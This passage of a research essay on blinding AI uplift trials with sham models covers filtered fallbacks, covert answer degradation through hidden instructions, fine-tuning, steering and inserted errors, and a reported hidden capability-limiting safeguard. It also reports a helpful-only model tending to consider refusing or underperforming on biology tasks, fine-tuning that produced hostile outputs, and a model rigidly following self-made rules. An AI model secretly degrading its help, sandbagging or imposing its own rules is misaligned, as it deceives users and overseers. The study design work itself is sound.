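A filtered model is a poor sham for a study of how much AI helps compared with the web. The filter blocks the requests that look most dangerous, but the model still helps with ordinary difficulties, such as understanding the task, getting started and finding a mistake, which are much of what holds novices back.

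Many misuse experiments make the problem worse by using safe stand-ins for dangerous work, as Hong and colleagues did with non-pathogenic materials. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) suggests that models refuse cyber requests based on their resemblance to harmful content, without reasoning about the user's intent. A biology filter that worked the same way might not block a stand-in that looked innocent enough, and the sham would then work like the full model. The filter might also block a safe stand-in that looked dangerous.

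Researchers would need to find out which of these happens before recruiting anyone. They could give both versions the questions from a pilot study and count how often the filter acts. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including a condition in which the AI works alone. This would also be a useful early check on a sham, because a filtered model that completes the task by itself is not inert.

A filtered model that fails a task alone may still help a person succeed at it. To show that it doesn't, researchers would have to run a trial comparing it with internet access alone, and finding "no significant difference" would not be enough. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, ruling out an effect larger than 5 points in either direction would take about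 274 people per group, assuming the true effect is zero and the researchers want an 80% chance of success. Few teams could afford a trial with more than 500 people just to test their placebo.

A filtered model makes more sense when the question is about specialist knowledge, such as expertise in virology, because the comparison group should then still get general help. The ideal comparator would be a copy of the model that lacks only that expertise and otherwise writes normally. No published uplift study of misuse has yet used such a pair.

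### What Fable and Mythos would compare

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The two models have the same weights, according to their system card, but Fable has additional safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

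A biology trial would have been very different from an average session, because at launch Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to an Opus model. Users could also easily see the fallback. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that they get a notice explaining the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check files and search results, so uploading a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is harmless.

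The newest versions, released in November, work in much the same way, but the fallback model now depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that most Claude applications send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5.5, another recent model, has a similar biology filter and also falls back to Opus 5, with a notice.

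A trial that gave one group Mythos 5.2 and another Fable 5.2 would therefore compare identical models on everyday requests and Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5 on flagged biology requests. Because conversations stay with Opus after a switch, many people in the Fable group might use Opus 5 for most of their work, including questions that Fable would have answered. The trial would then be close to a comparison with an older model, except that participants would know they were using the older model.

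The difference between the groups would depend on the subject. Opus 5 does almost as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's virology test, so falling back to it might barely hinder a biology participant. The system card for Mythos 5 describes it as far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing software exploits, so a fallback would hinder hackers in the Fable group more. If the filter acted on only some of the important requests, the difference would shrink further. Suppose using Mythos throughout adds 12 points to what people achieve with Opus 5, but only half of this gain comes from requests that the filter catches. If people returned to Fable after each fallback, the groups would differ by only 6 points.

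Researchers who connect to the models through Anthropic's programming interface have more control. By default, it blocks flagged requests and gives a reason, but developers can set up a fallback and build their own chat window. A study could presumably leave model names and switching notices out of that window for both groups, though any change in the writing would remain. Researchers could also keep the default block without a fallback. The sham would then give much less help, but every refusal would be obvious, which would make the sham less convincing.

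Mythos also has some safeguards, since Anthropic lifts only particular ones for approved users. Anthropic's own uplift trials of Mythos 5 used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic reports that even this version showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use work can serve both good and harmful ends), though it thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Comparing Fable with Mythos would measure only the effect of the additional safeguards that separate the two products. Measuring the effect of all safeguards would require the helpful-only version, which Anthropic does not sell.

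A commercial filter can also change during a study. In August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5's classifiers, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. An eight-week trial that began in July would have had two shams, the second probably more helpful than the first. Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after their launch, which could have stopped a trial. Researchers would need Anthropic's agreement to keep the model and its classifiers fixed, and a record of every fallback in case Anthropic could not do so.

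## Can a model's answers be made worse without users noticing?

Researchers have little control over how much an older or safety-filtered model helps. They could in principle control this with a degraded model, by weakening the model under test only on the task in the study.

To pass as the original, the degraded model would have to match its tone, answer length, speed, confidence and ordinary competence. A novice can check whether a chatbot has converted units or summarized a web page correctly, and a chatbot that got these wrong would look broken. Only the useful content on the task should differ. This is hard to achieve because ordinary competence also helps with the task, as it does in a filtered model.

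Confidence may be the easiest of these to match, because models often sound just as sure when they are wrong. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that experts who tested the model on chemistry found it presented calculated figures with the same confidence whether it had sourced, estimated or invented them. The only way to tell was to recalculate the figures, which few novices could do.

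### Ways to weaken the answers

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | How much the model tells the user | Its knowledge and speed |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | The model's habits, and sometimes its knowledge | Speed and the look of the chat |
| Steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) | The general direction of its answers | Its stored weights and the user's prompt |
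| Less reasoning time | Planning and problems with many steps | Most recall of facts |
| Fewer tools | Searching, calculating or reading images | Tone and general knowledge |
| Inserted errors | Particular figures or steps in finished answers | Everything else |

Hidden instructions are the cheapest method and work even with a commercial model that researchers cannot alter. The participant never sees these instructions, which tell the model to stay general and leave out working details. But the model can still produce those details, so a participant who keeps asking may get them. In a long conversation, the model may also gradually stop following its instructions, or reveal them.

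Fine-tuning leaves no hidden text that the model could reveal. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, researchers train a small set of extra weights and leave the original ones unchanged, so they can switch the degradation on and off. But fine-tuning can have wide side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time. A sham model trained to slip mistakes into laboratory advice might likewise become harmful in unplanned ways.

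Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can compare the activations behind detailed answers with those behind vague ones, then add the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations as it runs. They can freely adjust the strength to tune the sham, but strong steering tends to make the text incoherent. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so researchers need either downloadable weights or the developer's help.

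Reducing a model's reasoning time makes it answer sooner, but adding a delay in the chat window can hide this. Removing tools is harder to hide from anyone who asks the model to read a photograph. It also may not weaken the sham much, since participants can still search the web themselves.

A second program can insert errors by editing each answer before the participant sees it, perhaps changing a figure or dropping a step. The style stays the same, and researchers have an exact record of the changes. The program has to make the same edits to the conversation history the model receives, or the model might later contradict a false figure.

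### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic briefly used hidden degradation on its customers in June 2026. The original system card for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, described a safeguard for requests about building the most advanced language models, such as setting up their initial training or designing specialized chips. The safeguard would limit Fable's effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" without notifying users, whereas biology and cybersecurity requests visibly went to another model. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but the blogger Willison (2026) copied the first version.

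Anthropic reports in the card's section on model welfare that early prototypes of its answer-weakening safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. The model showed no more signs of distress with the launched version than with no safeguard. That comparison does not show whether users would have noticed the weaker answers.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. It said it kept the restriction secret because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms, according to the company's statement quoted by Willison.

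*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers began objecting within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. He called an AI model that gets less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't handled these requests openly, as it had the others. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that some critics feared academics would not be able to benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

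Another objection was that the secret restrictions might spread. mkotlikov argued in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that customers cannot know in advance which of their projects Anthropic will regard as competition, because it keeps adding products. mkotlikov also complained that Anthropic had chosen "silent degradation rather than an honest no".

Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It would send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Anthropic revised the system card the next day. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

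Nobody appears to have detected the hidden safeguard from Fable's answers alone. The outcry Goldman describes began with the paragraph in the system card. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports instead that researchers noticed Fable quietly rerouting requests and found nothing about it in the documentation. But it names none of them, and the original card had disclosed the restriction and ruled out rerouting.

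The lack of detection is weak evidence that hidden degradation works, because the safeguard lasted only about two days and affected very few requests. In an uplift study, participants would get weakened answers to every important question, perhaps for weeks. Goldman also mentions that earlier in 2026, developers complained that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse. People who use the tool every day and can run the code it writes are well placed to notice a decline.

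Users can also see degradation that isn't there. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) recounts how several developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their AI projects in November 2026. One said his model ran 1.6 times faster after he removed Claude's changes. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", but admitted to the two days in June.

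Arbus blamed ordinary mistakes and excessive caution, the Vietnamese news site Soha reported in *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*. He said that on long tasks, Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made up for itself. He acknowledged that Anthropic limits the AI research ability of the newer Fable 5.2, but distinguished this from secretly damaging users' work. Some accusers had treated Claude's admissions of error as evidence, but Drew Breunig, the founder of another company, pointed out that chatbots nearly always apologize when challenged, even if they were right.

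If Arbus is correct, the accusers mistook a real model's normal faults for deliberate degradation. Participants in an uplift study may do the same, especially if they remember the events of June. Complaints about bad answers would therefore be evidence that the sham group had noticed the degradation only if that group complained more often than people with the real model.

Much of the critics' argument does not apply to a study whose participants have agreed that some versions may be designed to give worse answers. Unlike Fable's users, who were paying for the tool and relying on it for their own work, study participants are paid for their time, work on a task the researchers set, and learn the truth at the end. Still, a developer that recently apologized for hiding a safeguard may not want to help build another hidden restriction, even for research.

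### When wrong answers mislead

A chatbot that gives wrong answers can leave people worse off than no chatbot at all. Suppose that the internet-only group scores 40 on average and the new-model group scores 60, so the model adds 20 points. A third group follows some of a sham's false advice and scores 32. Then

60 − 40 = (60 − 32) + (32 − 40), or 20 = 28 − 8.

A study that compared the new model only with the sham would report an uplift of 28 points, which is 40% too high. The extra 8 points appear because the sham lowers its users' scores. Adding an internet-only group would show the true uplift of 20 points.

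Trust widens the score gap between a new model and a misleading sham, because it helps people with a good tool and hurts people with a misleading one. Suppose skeptical users would score 37 with the sham and 56 with the new model, while trusting users would score 32 and 60. The difference is 19 points for skeptical users and 28 for trusting users. So even if the blind holds perfectly and the sham and new-model groups are equally confident in their tools, the measured difference will still depend on how confident they are.

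*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a similar design. It asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from a standard AI model, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

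If the biased model had been the only comparator, the standard model would have appeared to raise accuracy by 14.2 points, nearly five times its actual benefit. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that each prediction was based on, which could have shown them that the biased model was using the wrong parts. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly smaller than the drop without the images.

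In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

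Occasional errors among good answers therefore seem hard to notice, particularly for beginners, which is also why they do a lot of damage. Unlike the people in these experiments, a chatbot user can ask follow-up questions or try the advice out. This should expose some errors, though often only after the user has wasted time or materials.

Leaving information out should do less harm than inserting errors. Someone who gets a vague answer can look for the details on the web, as the internet-only group would, while someone who gets a precise but false figure has no reason to keep looking. But people are also more likely to notice vagueness, so the most convincing way to degrade a model may also distort the comparison most.

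### Tuning the sham in a pilot

Researchers could try to remove the distortion by adjusting the sham until its users do as well as people with only the internet. They might steer the model at several strengths and test each version on a small group. Suppose average scores fall from 60 without steering to 52, 44 and 36 at strengths 1, 2 and 3, and an internet-only group scores 40. The right strength would be about 2.5. The team would then test that version on new people, since the match in scores could be due to chance.

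Small pilots give imprecise estimates. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing two groups of 25 gives a 95% interval of about 11 points either side of the observed difference. A sham that appears to match internet access exactly could be 8 points worse. Testing four strengths and an internet-only group with 25 people each would take 125 people and cost about $1.6 million, at the cost per participant in the wet-lab trial of Hong and colleagues. A team could save money by tuning the sham on a shorter task, but the strength chosen that way might not be right for the main task.

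An exact match between the sham and internet-only groups can also hide effects that cancel out. The sham's residual help might add 6 points and belief in the tool 2, while bad advice takes away 8. Both groups would then score 40, even though the sham is not inert.

A deeper problem arises if pilot participants believe they have the new model. The researchers would then be weakening the sham until the effects of belief, help and harm added up to zero. In the main trial, participants using the new model would score 20 points higher than both control groups, and the team might conclude that expectancy had no effect, even though the tuning would have produced that result however large the expectancy effect was.

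A better pilot would tell participants that they have a weakened model. Once they score about the same as the internet-only group, the researchers could keep the settings and present the sham as the new model in the main trial. Any difference between the sham and internet-only groups would then come mainly from belief. If the internet-only group scored 40 and sham users scored 42, belief would have added 2 points. If sham users scored 37, belief might have led them to follow more bad advice.

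That method relies on the label in the pilot. The label might discourage people, or it might barely lower their expectations, as Kloft and colleagues found when they described a fake AI as harmful. Help and harm could still cancel out. For example, an average score of 40 might come from half the users scoring 52 and the other half scoring 28. The researchers should therefore compare the averages, the spread of scores and the results on each step, and check whether failures resulted from the sham's advice. The balance between help and harm could also shift during a long trial as people learn which kinds of answers to ignore.

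### False advice in a laboratory

Bad advice in a study of written plans lowers the participant's score, but in a laboratory it could injure someone. Even when the organisms are harmless, participants may handle corrosive chemicals, hot liquids or sharp instruments. Novices are the most likely to follow a dangerous suggestion because they don't recognize the danger.

The degradation should therefore never affect advice about protective equipment, mixing chemicals, handling equipment or disposing of waste. This is easier to guarantee with inserted errors than with the other methods. A laboratory safety officer could approve a fixed list of changes in advance, each of which could only make a procedure fail or take longer. Nobody could write such a list for a fine-tuned or steered model, because its mistakes are unpredictable. Another program could screen the model's answers, but would probably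 miss some dangerous ones.

The real model can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that experts who tested Mythos 5 found that it made errors calculating chemical quantities and proposed plans that were too optimistic at first. Every group therefore needs accurate safety training, written rules that override anything a chatbot suggests, and a supervisor who can stop the work. The supervisors should not know who has the sham, and should record each time they step in. Otherwise, correcting dangerous advice could help participants in ways the experiment doesn't measure, probably more often in the sham group.

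After the experiment, the researchers should tell participants which advice was false, since some may use the procedures again. This is simple with inserted errors, because the program logs each one. With a fine-tuned or steered model, someone who knows the subject would have to read the conversations to find the mistakes.

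## How soon would participants work out which model they have?

No misuse trial has given participants a sham chatbot and asked them what they thought they had, so none has measured how long the sham would fool them. The best available evidence comes from blind comparisons of chatbots, attempts to identify models by their writing, and cases where a company's chatbot got worse without warning.

### What would give a sham away

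| Sign | Shams most likely to show it | Can researchers hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Safety-filtered model | Only by substituting a weaker answer |
| Notice of a switch to another model | Safety-filtered model with a fallback | Yes, in a chat window they build themselves |
| Outdated knowledge | Older model, fallback | Mostly, by giving every model web search |
| Speed | Older model, fallback, less reasoning time | Yes, if the sham is the faster model |
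| Length and formatting | Older model, fallback | Mostly |
| Word choice and manner | Older model, fallback, some fine-tuned or steered models | Only partly |
| Vagueness | Degraded model, safe partial answers | No |
| Errors the participant can check | Any, especially one with inserted errors | No, short of giving more help |
| The model's account of its identity | Older model, fallback | Yes, with a hidden instruction |

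Participants would learn almost nothing by asking a chatbot which model it is. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied how customers might catch a reseller that secretly swaps in a cheaper model. DeepSeek's model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and every substitute claimed to be the model the customer had paid for when given a hidden instruction to do so. In a trial, researchers could instruct both the real and sham models to decline such questions, so that the sham would not give a false identity.

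Outdated knowledge is weak evidence that a participant has the older model, because new models are out of date too. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 was released in November 2026 but that its knowledge ends in June. Neither model could answer a question about last month's news. To identify the older one, a participant would have to ask about events between the two models' knowledge cutoffs.

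A chat interface can delay a fast model's replies, but it can't speed up a slow model. Uneven response times could also make participants suspicious. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found that many had substituted other models. It recommends flagging a service if the standard deviation of its response times exceeds 15% of the average. Few people would notice variation that small, but they might notice if a sham usually took a minute and sometimes answered in two seconds, which could happen if a fallback model handled some requests.

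A model's writing style is harder to hide. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell which of four models had written an answer, and it was right 96.3% of the time. Accuracy fell only to 93.0% when they told the models to keep answers under 100 words, and to 91.4% when they banned lists and other formatting. It stayed above 90% when another model rephrased the answers. Removing formatting would probably reduce a person's accuracy more than the program's, since people notice formatting first.

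Errors can reveal any sham because participants in an uplift study usually have web access too. They can look up a figure that seems odd, and a sham with inserted errors will sometimes contradict the first page they find.

### Preferring, telling apart and identifying

A trial participant would have to identify a model they see alone. Most of the evidence is about which of two models people prefer, or whether they can tell two models apart side by side.

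The best-known blind votes came after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users complained that the new model was cold. An anonymous developer built a website that showed visitors unlabeled pairs of answers, one from each model, for 5, 10 or 20 rounds. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. The developer had told both models to give short, unformatted answers because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which".

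Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI models, had 490 paid evaluators compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations on personal topics. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. The evaluators spent 750 hours in total, or about 53 minutes per conversation, including the time to write their ratings.

Near-even votes could mean that evaluators couldn't tell the models apart and chose at random, or that they all saw the difference but disagreed about which model they preferred. The comments collected by Surge AI suggest that many did see a difference. They describe GPT-4o as flattering users and using a lot of emojis, and GPT-5 as constantly ending its responses with an offer to do something else.

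The votes show that a newer model may not seem better. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a mathematics competition test and GPT-4o scored 71%, according to VentureBeat, yet people chatting with them were almost evenly split. Both blind tests used a version of GPT-5 that does not reason before answering, so the real gap in ability was probably smaller than the gap in scores.

There is much less evidence on whether people can tell models apart. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that Sun and colleagues also tried their program's task themselves, and were right only 60% to 70% of the time with two models. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proper experiment, but with image generators. Each of 69 people studied nine labeled images from each of two models and then sorted ten new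 ones by model.

| Who or what judged | Task | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Carnegie Mellon researchers | Two chatbots | 60–70% | 50% |
| People with labeled examples | Two image generators | 62.6% | 50% |
| People who also got a one-sentence hint | Two image generators | 71.6% | 50% |
| Trained program | Five companies' chatbots | 97.1% | 20% |
| Trained program | Two sizes of the same model | 63.1–85.5% | 50% |
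| Trained program | One model, two ways of choosing its words | 50.0–59.6% | 50% |

The program's results suggest that a sham from the same developer is much harder to recognize than one from a competitor. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A program identified a model's family 80.4% of the time but the individual model only 49.6% of the time. Technical writing may also leave less room for style. Programs told pairs of models apart about 80% to 90% of the time when the models' only task was to polish scientific abstracts. *Beyond Via* (2026) suggests that the differences between models are narrowing.

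Even these tasks are easier than a trial participant's. The people who sorted images could see labeled examples, and the programs had been trained on thousands of answers from each model. A participant sees one unlabeled model and can compare it only with memories of other chatbots. There appears to be no published figure for how often people in that position identify the model correctly.

### When a live service got worse

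Users of a commercial chatbot also see one model at a time, though they remember how it behaved before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on August 5, 2025, and sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. On August 29, a routine change made the fault much more common, and complaints jumped that day. At its worst, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period got at least one bad answer because of it.

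A second fault, which began on August 25, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. Anyone who saw them would know immediately that something was wrong, rather than only suspecting it as they might with a slightly worse answer.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 to three causes. On March 4, Anthropic reduced how long the model reasoned by default. A message in the program told users about the change, and they soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug made the model forget its earlier reasoning, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repetitive. From April 16 to 20, an instruction to keep answers short made its code worse, with a 3% drop on one of Anthropic's tests.

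The 2026 case is the closest to a degraded sham, because two of the changes (less reasoning and a hidden instruction) are methods that researchers might use. People noticed within days or weeks, but Claude Code has so many users that complaints would have appeared even if only one in a thousand had noticed. After the first change, Anthropic added notices about how to restore the longer reasoning, but most users kept the new setting. They may not have noticed the difference, or may not have minded it. Anthropic's own staff, who used the tool every day, could not at first reproduce the problems.

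A larger drop can become obvious in a day. When GPT-5 launched, the program that chose which version answered each question broke for part of the day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Those users knew they had a new model and were looking for differences, as participants who know about a sham would be.

People also perceive declines in models that haven't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. They counted only votes on models that had stayed the same. The share of votes that rejected both answers averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also became harsher over time. In 2024, voters' choices between the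 two models showed no such drift. So people given the real model in an eight-week trial might also grow more critical of it.

### Counting clues

A simple calculation shows how quickly weak clues add up. Suppose a participant starts out thinking she is equally likely to have the new model or the sham. Each exchange gives her one independent clue, which points to the right answer with probability p. By Bayes' rule, each clue multiplies the odds of the answer it points to by r = p/(1 − p). She makes up her mind when she is 90% confident, which means odds of 9 to 1.

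She gets there when the clues on one side outnumber those on the other by k, the smallest whole number for which r^k is at least 9. The average number of exchanges this takes is

k/(2p − 1) × (r^k − 1)/(r^k + 1).

| Chance that a clue is right (p) | Lead needed (k) | Average exchanges | Time at 20 exchanges an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 11 | 88 | 4.4 hours |
| 0.60 | 6 | 25 | 1.3 hours |
| 0.70 | 3 | 6 | 19 minutes |
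| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 3 minutes |

About one participant in ten would make up her mind wrongly at p = 0.55, and one in twenty at p = 0.95.

At 20 exchanges an hour, an hour-long study would be safe only if the clues were very weak. By the end, about 4% of participants would have decided which model they had if p were 0.55, and almost all would have if p were 0.70. A 16-hour study, like Anthropic's virology trial, would allow 320 exchanges, and about 99% of participants would have decided by then even at p = 0.55. For the average participant to stay unsure that long, p would have to be below about 0.53. In an eight-week study with 20 exchanges a day, five days a week, p would have to be below about 0.52.

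An undisguised refusal or switching notice probably identifies the model correctly about 95% of the time. For writing style, a reasonable upper guess is the 60% to 70% accuracy that the Carnegie Mellon researchers achieved, since they knew which two models they were choosing between. Accuracy might be closer to 55% for a participant who sees only one model, in a chat window that hides its formatting and speed. Nobody has measured this figure, and the time participants take to work out which model they have depends heavily on it. If p is the probability that a clue points to the right model, the average number of weak clues needed is roughly 0.22/(p − 0.5)², so halving the advantage over chance makes the blind last four times as long.

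The model also relies on assumptions that would fail in a real trial, some of which make the blind look weaker than it would be. For example, many clues would be repeats. Once a participant has noticed that a chatbot often uses bulleted lists, seeing another list gives her no new evidence. If only one exchange in five held a new clue, the number of exchanges needed would rise from 88 to 440, more than a 16-hour study would allow. She might run out of new clues and never become sure, or she might mistake repeated clues for new evidence and become sure of something false.

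A participant may also not know how to interpret a clue, because she has no reference model. A curt answer could come from a new model trained to be concise or from an old one that knows little. Participants may treat every disappointing answer as a sign of the sham. Suppose that 70% of the sham's answers disappoint them, and 60% of the new model's do too because the task is hard. If they decide as soon as disappointing answers outnumber satisfactory ones by three, or the reverse, about 93% of the sham group and 77% of the new-model group will conclude that they have the sham. Both groups would then use their tools with little confidence.

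The even starting odds assume that participants know there is a sham. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a trial of a chatbot that helps students revise essays, the control group used a simpler chatbot, and nobody told the students that the trial was comparing two. A participant with no such warning might think there was only a 5% chance that she had a sham. If she did have one, and still noticed clues, she would need about 260 exchanges to become 90% sure of it at p = 0.55, and about 18 at p = 0.70. Participants in an uplift study would rarely be this unsuspecting, since an ethics board would probably want them to know that the models differ.

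In another respect, the model is too optimistic, because it treats all clues as equally strong. A single unmistakable clue, such as a switching notice that the researchers failed to hide, can unblind a participant at once. If 1% of exchanges contain such a clue, 18% of participants will see at least one in an hour, 96% in 16 hours and practically everyone in eight weeks. In a long study, hiding rare giveaways may matter more than matching the sham's everyday style.

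An hour-long study that used an older model from the same developer as the sham could probably keep most participants unsure which model they had, provided the sham did not refuse requests. Over 16 hours, most might or might not remain unsure, and over eight weeks most would very likely form a firm opinion, right or wrong. If the sham were an ordinary safety-filtered model, participants would recognise it in the first session in which it refused a request.

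### Experience, other participants and other chatbots

Participants who use current models every day can compare the model they are given with the ones they know. Studies of whether people can recognize AI writing suggest that this experience matters, although telling AI writing from human writing is a different task from telling one model from another. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one of 300 articles. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 ordinary participants could not reliably tell news written by people from news written by models.

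Knowledge of the subject helps too. Loth and colleagues found that people who reported more expertise judged more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). Novices in a misuse study lack that expertise by design, and this is the sham's main protection. Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy fell after about 30 judgments, apparently from fatigue. A participant busy with a difficult task may stop looking for clues long before finding them all.

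Participants who compared notes would undo some of this protection. In the study by Peng and colleagues, one sentence about what to look for raised people's scores by 9 percentage points. In the clue-counting model, going from 62.6% to 71.6% cuts the average number of exchanges needed from 17 to six. Participants with the same tool can also pool their clues. If five did so, each would need only about 18 exchanges at p = 0.55 instead of 88.

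The layout of a laboratory therefore matters. In the wet-lab trial, Hong and colleagues put the two groups in separate spaces. If both groups had AI, this would stop participants from comparing the new model with the sham side by side, but those in the same room could still pool clues about the tool they shared. In a mixed room, participants could start comparing the models just by glancing at a neighbor's screen. Having participants work alone, as Hong and colleagues did, reduces both risks during sessions, but participants could still talk outside them.

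It is harder to stop participants from using other chatbots. A participant at home can type the same question into a public model and compare the answers. They can also paste in an answer and ask which model wrote it. Desai and colleagues tried this with stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Given one text and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, so this check would expose a sham from a different company.

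Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead. Participants with a recent sham from the same company as the new model would therefore learn little from its guess. Fable 5.2 would also probably tell participants with the new model that they had an old one, and they might believe it.

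Most participants could not run the technical tests used to catch dishonest resellers, and these tests are less reliable than they look. Tian found that asking a model for random numbers detected every substitute, but in long conversations the same test wrongly flagged a genuine Claude model 28% of the time. Tian also found that a model that takes over a conversation picks up the style of the one that began it. A trained program recognized a cheaper Claude model's answers 87% of the time in conversations that model began, and 54% of the time when the model took over from another. An unannounced switch to a fallback model partway through a conversation may therefore be harder to recognize by style than a sham model used from the start.

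Researchers could make the blind last longer by recruiting people who have hardly used AI. Such people are becoming scarce, and they would probably get less out of the new model because they wouldn't know how to prompt it or when to doubt it. People planning to misuse AI are likely to have used it before, so the participants who best represent them are among those most likely to recognize the sham.

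## How can a trial check its blind, and what if the blind fails?

Researchers can check a blind by asking participants which tool they think they have. The Bang index turns the answers into a score for each group:

Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone in the group.

People who answer "don't know" count only in the total. A score of 0 means that right and wrong guesses balance, 1 means that everyone guessed right, and −1 means that everyone guessed wrong. Suppose a trial gives 60 people a sham and 60 the new model:

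| Group | Guess sham | Guess new model | Don't know | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 36 | 12 | 12 | (36 − 12) ÷ 60 = 0.40 |
| New model | 18 | 30 | 12 | (30 − 18) ÷ 60 = 0.20 |

*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) mentions two rules of thumb, which count a blind as having held if the index is within 0.2 of zero or, less strictly, within 0.3. The sham group's index is outside both limits. But with 60 people in a group, the 95% intervals run from about 0.20 to 0.60 for the sham and from −0.02 to 0.42 for the new model. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise reporting such intervals and not relying on the cutoffs.

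The older James index gives one number for the whole trial, from 0 when everyone guesses right to 1 when nobody does. Random guessing gives 0.5. The formula is

James index = [1 + D + (1 − D) × K] ÷ 2,

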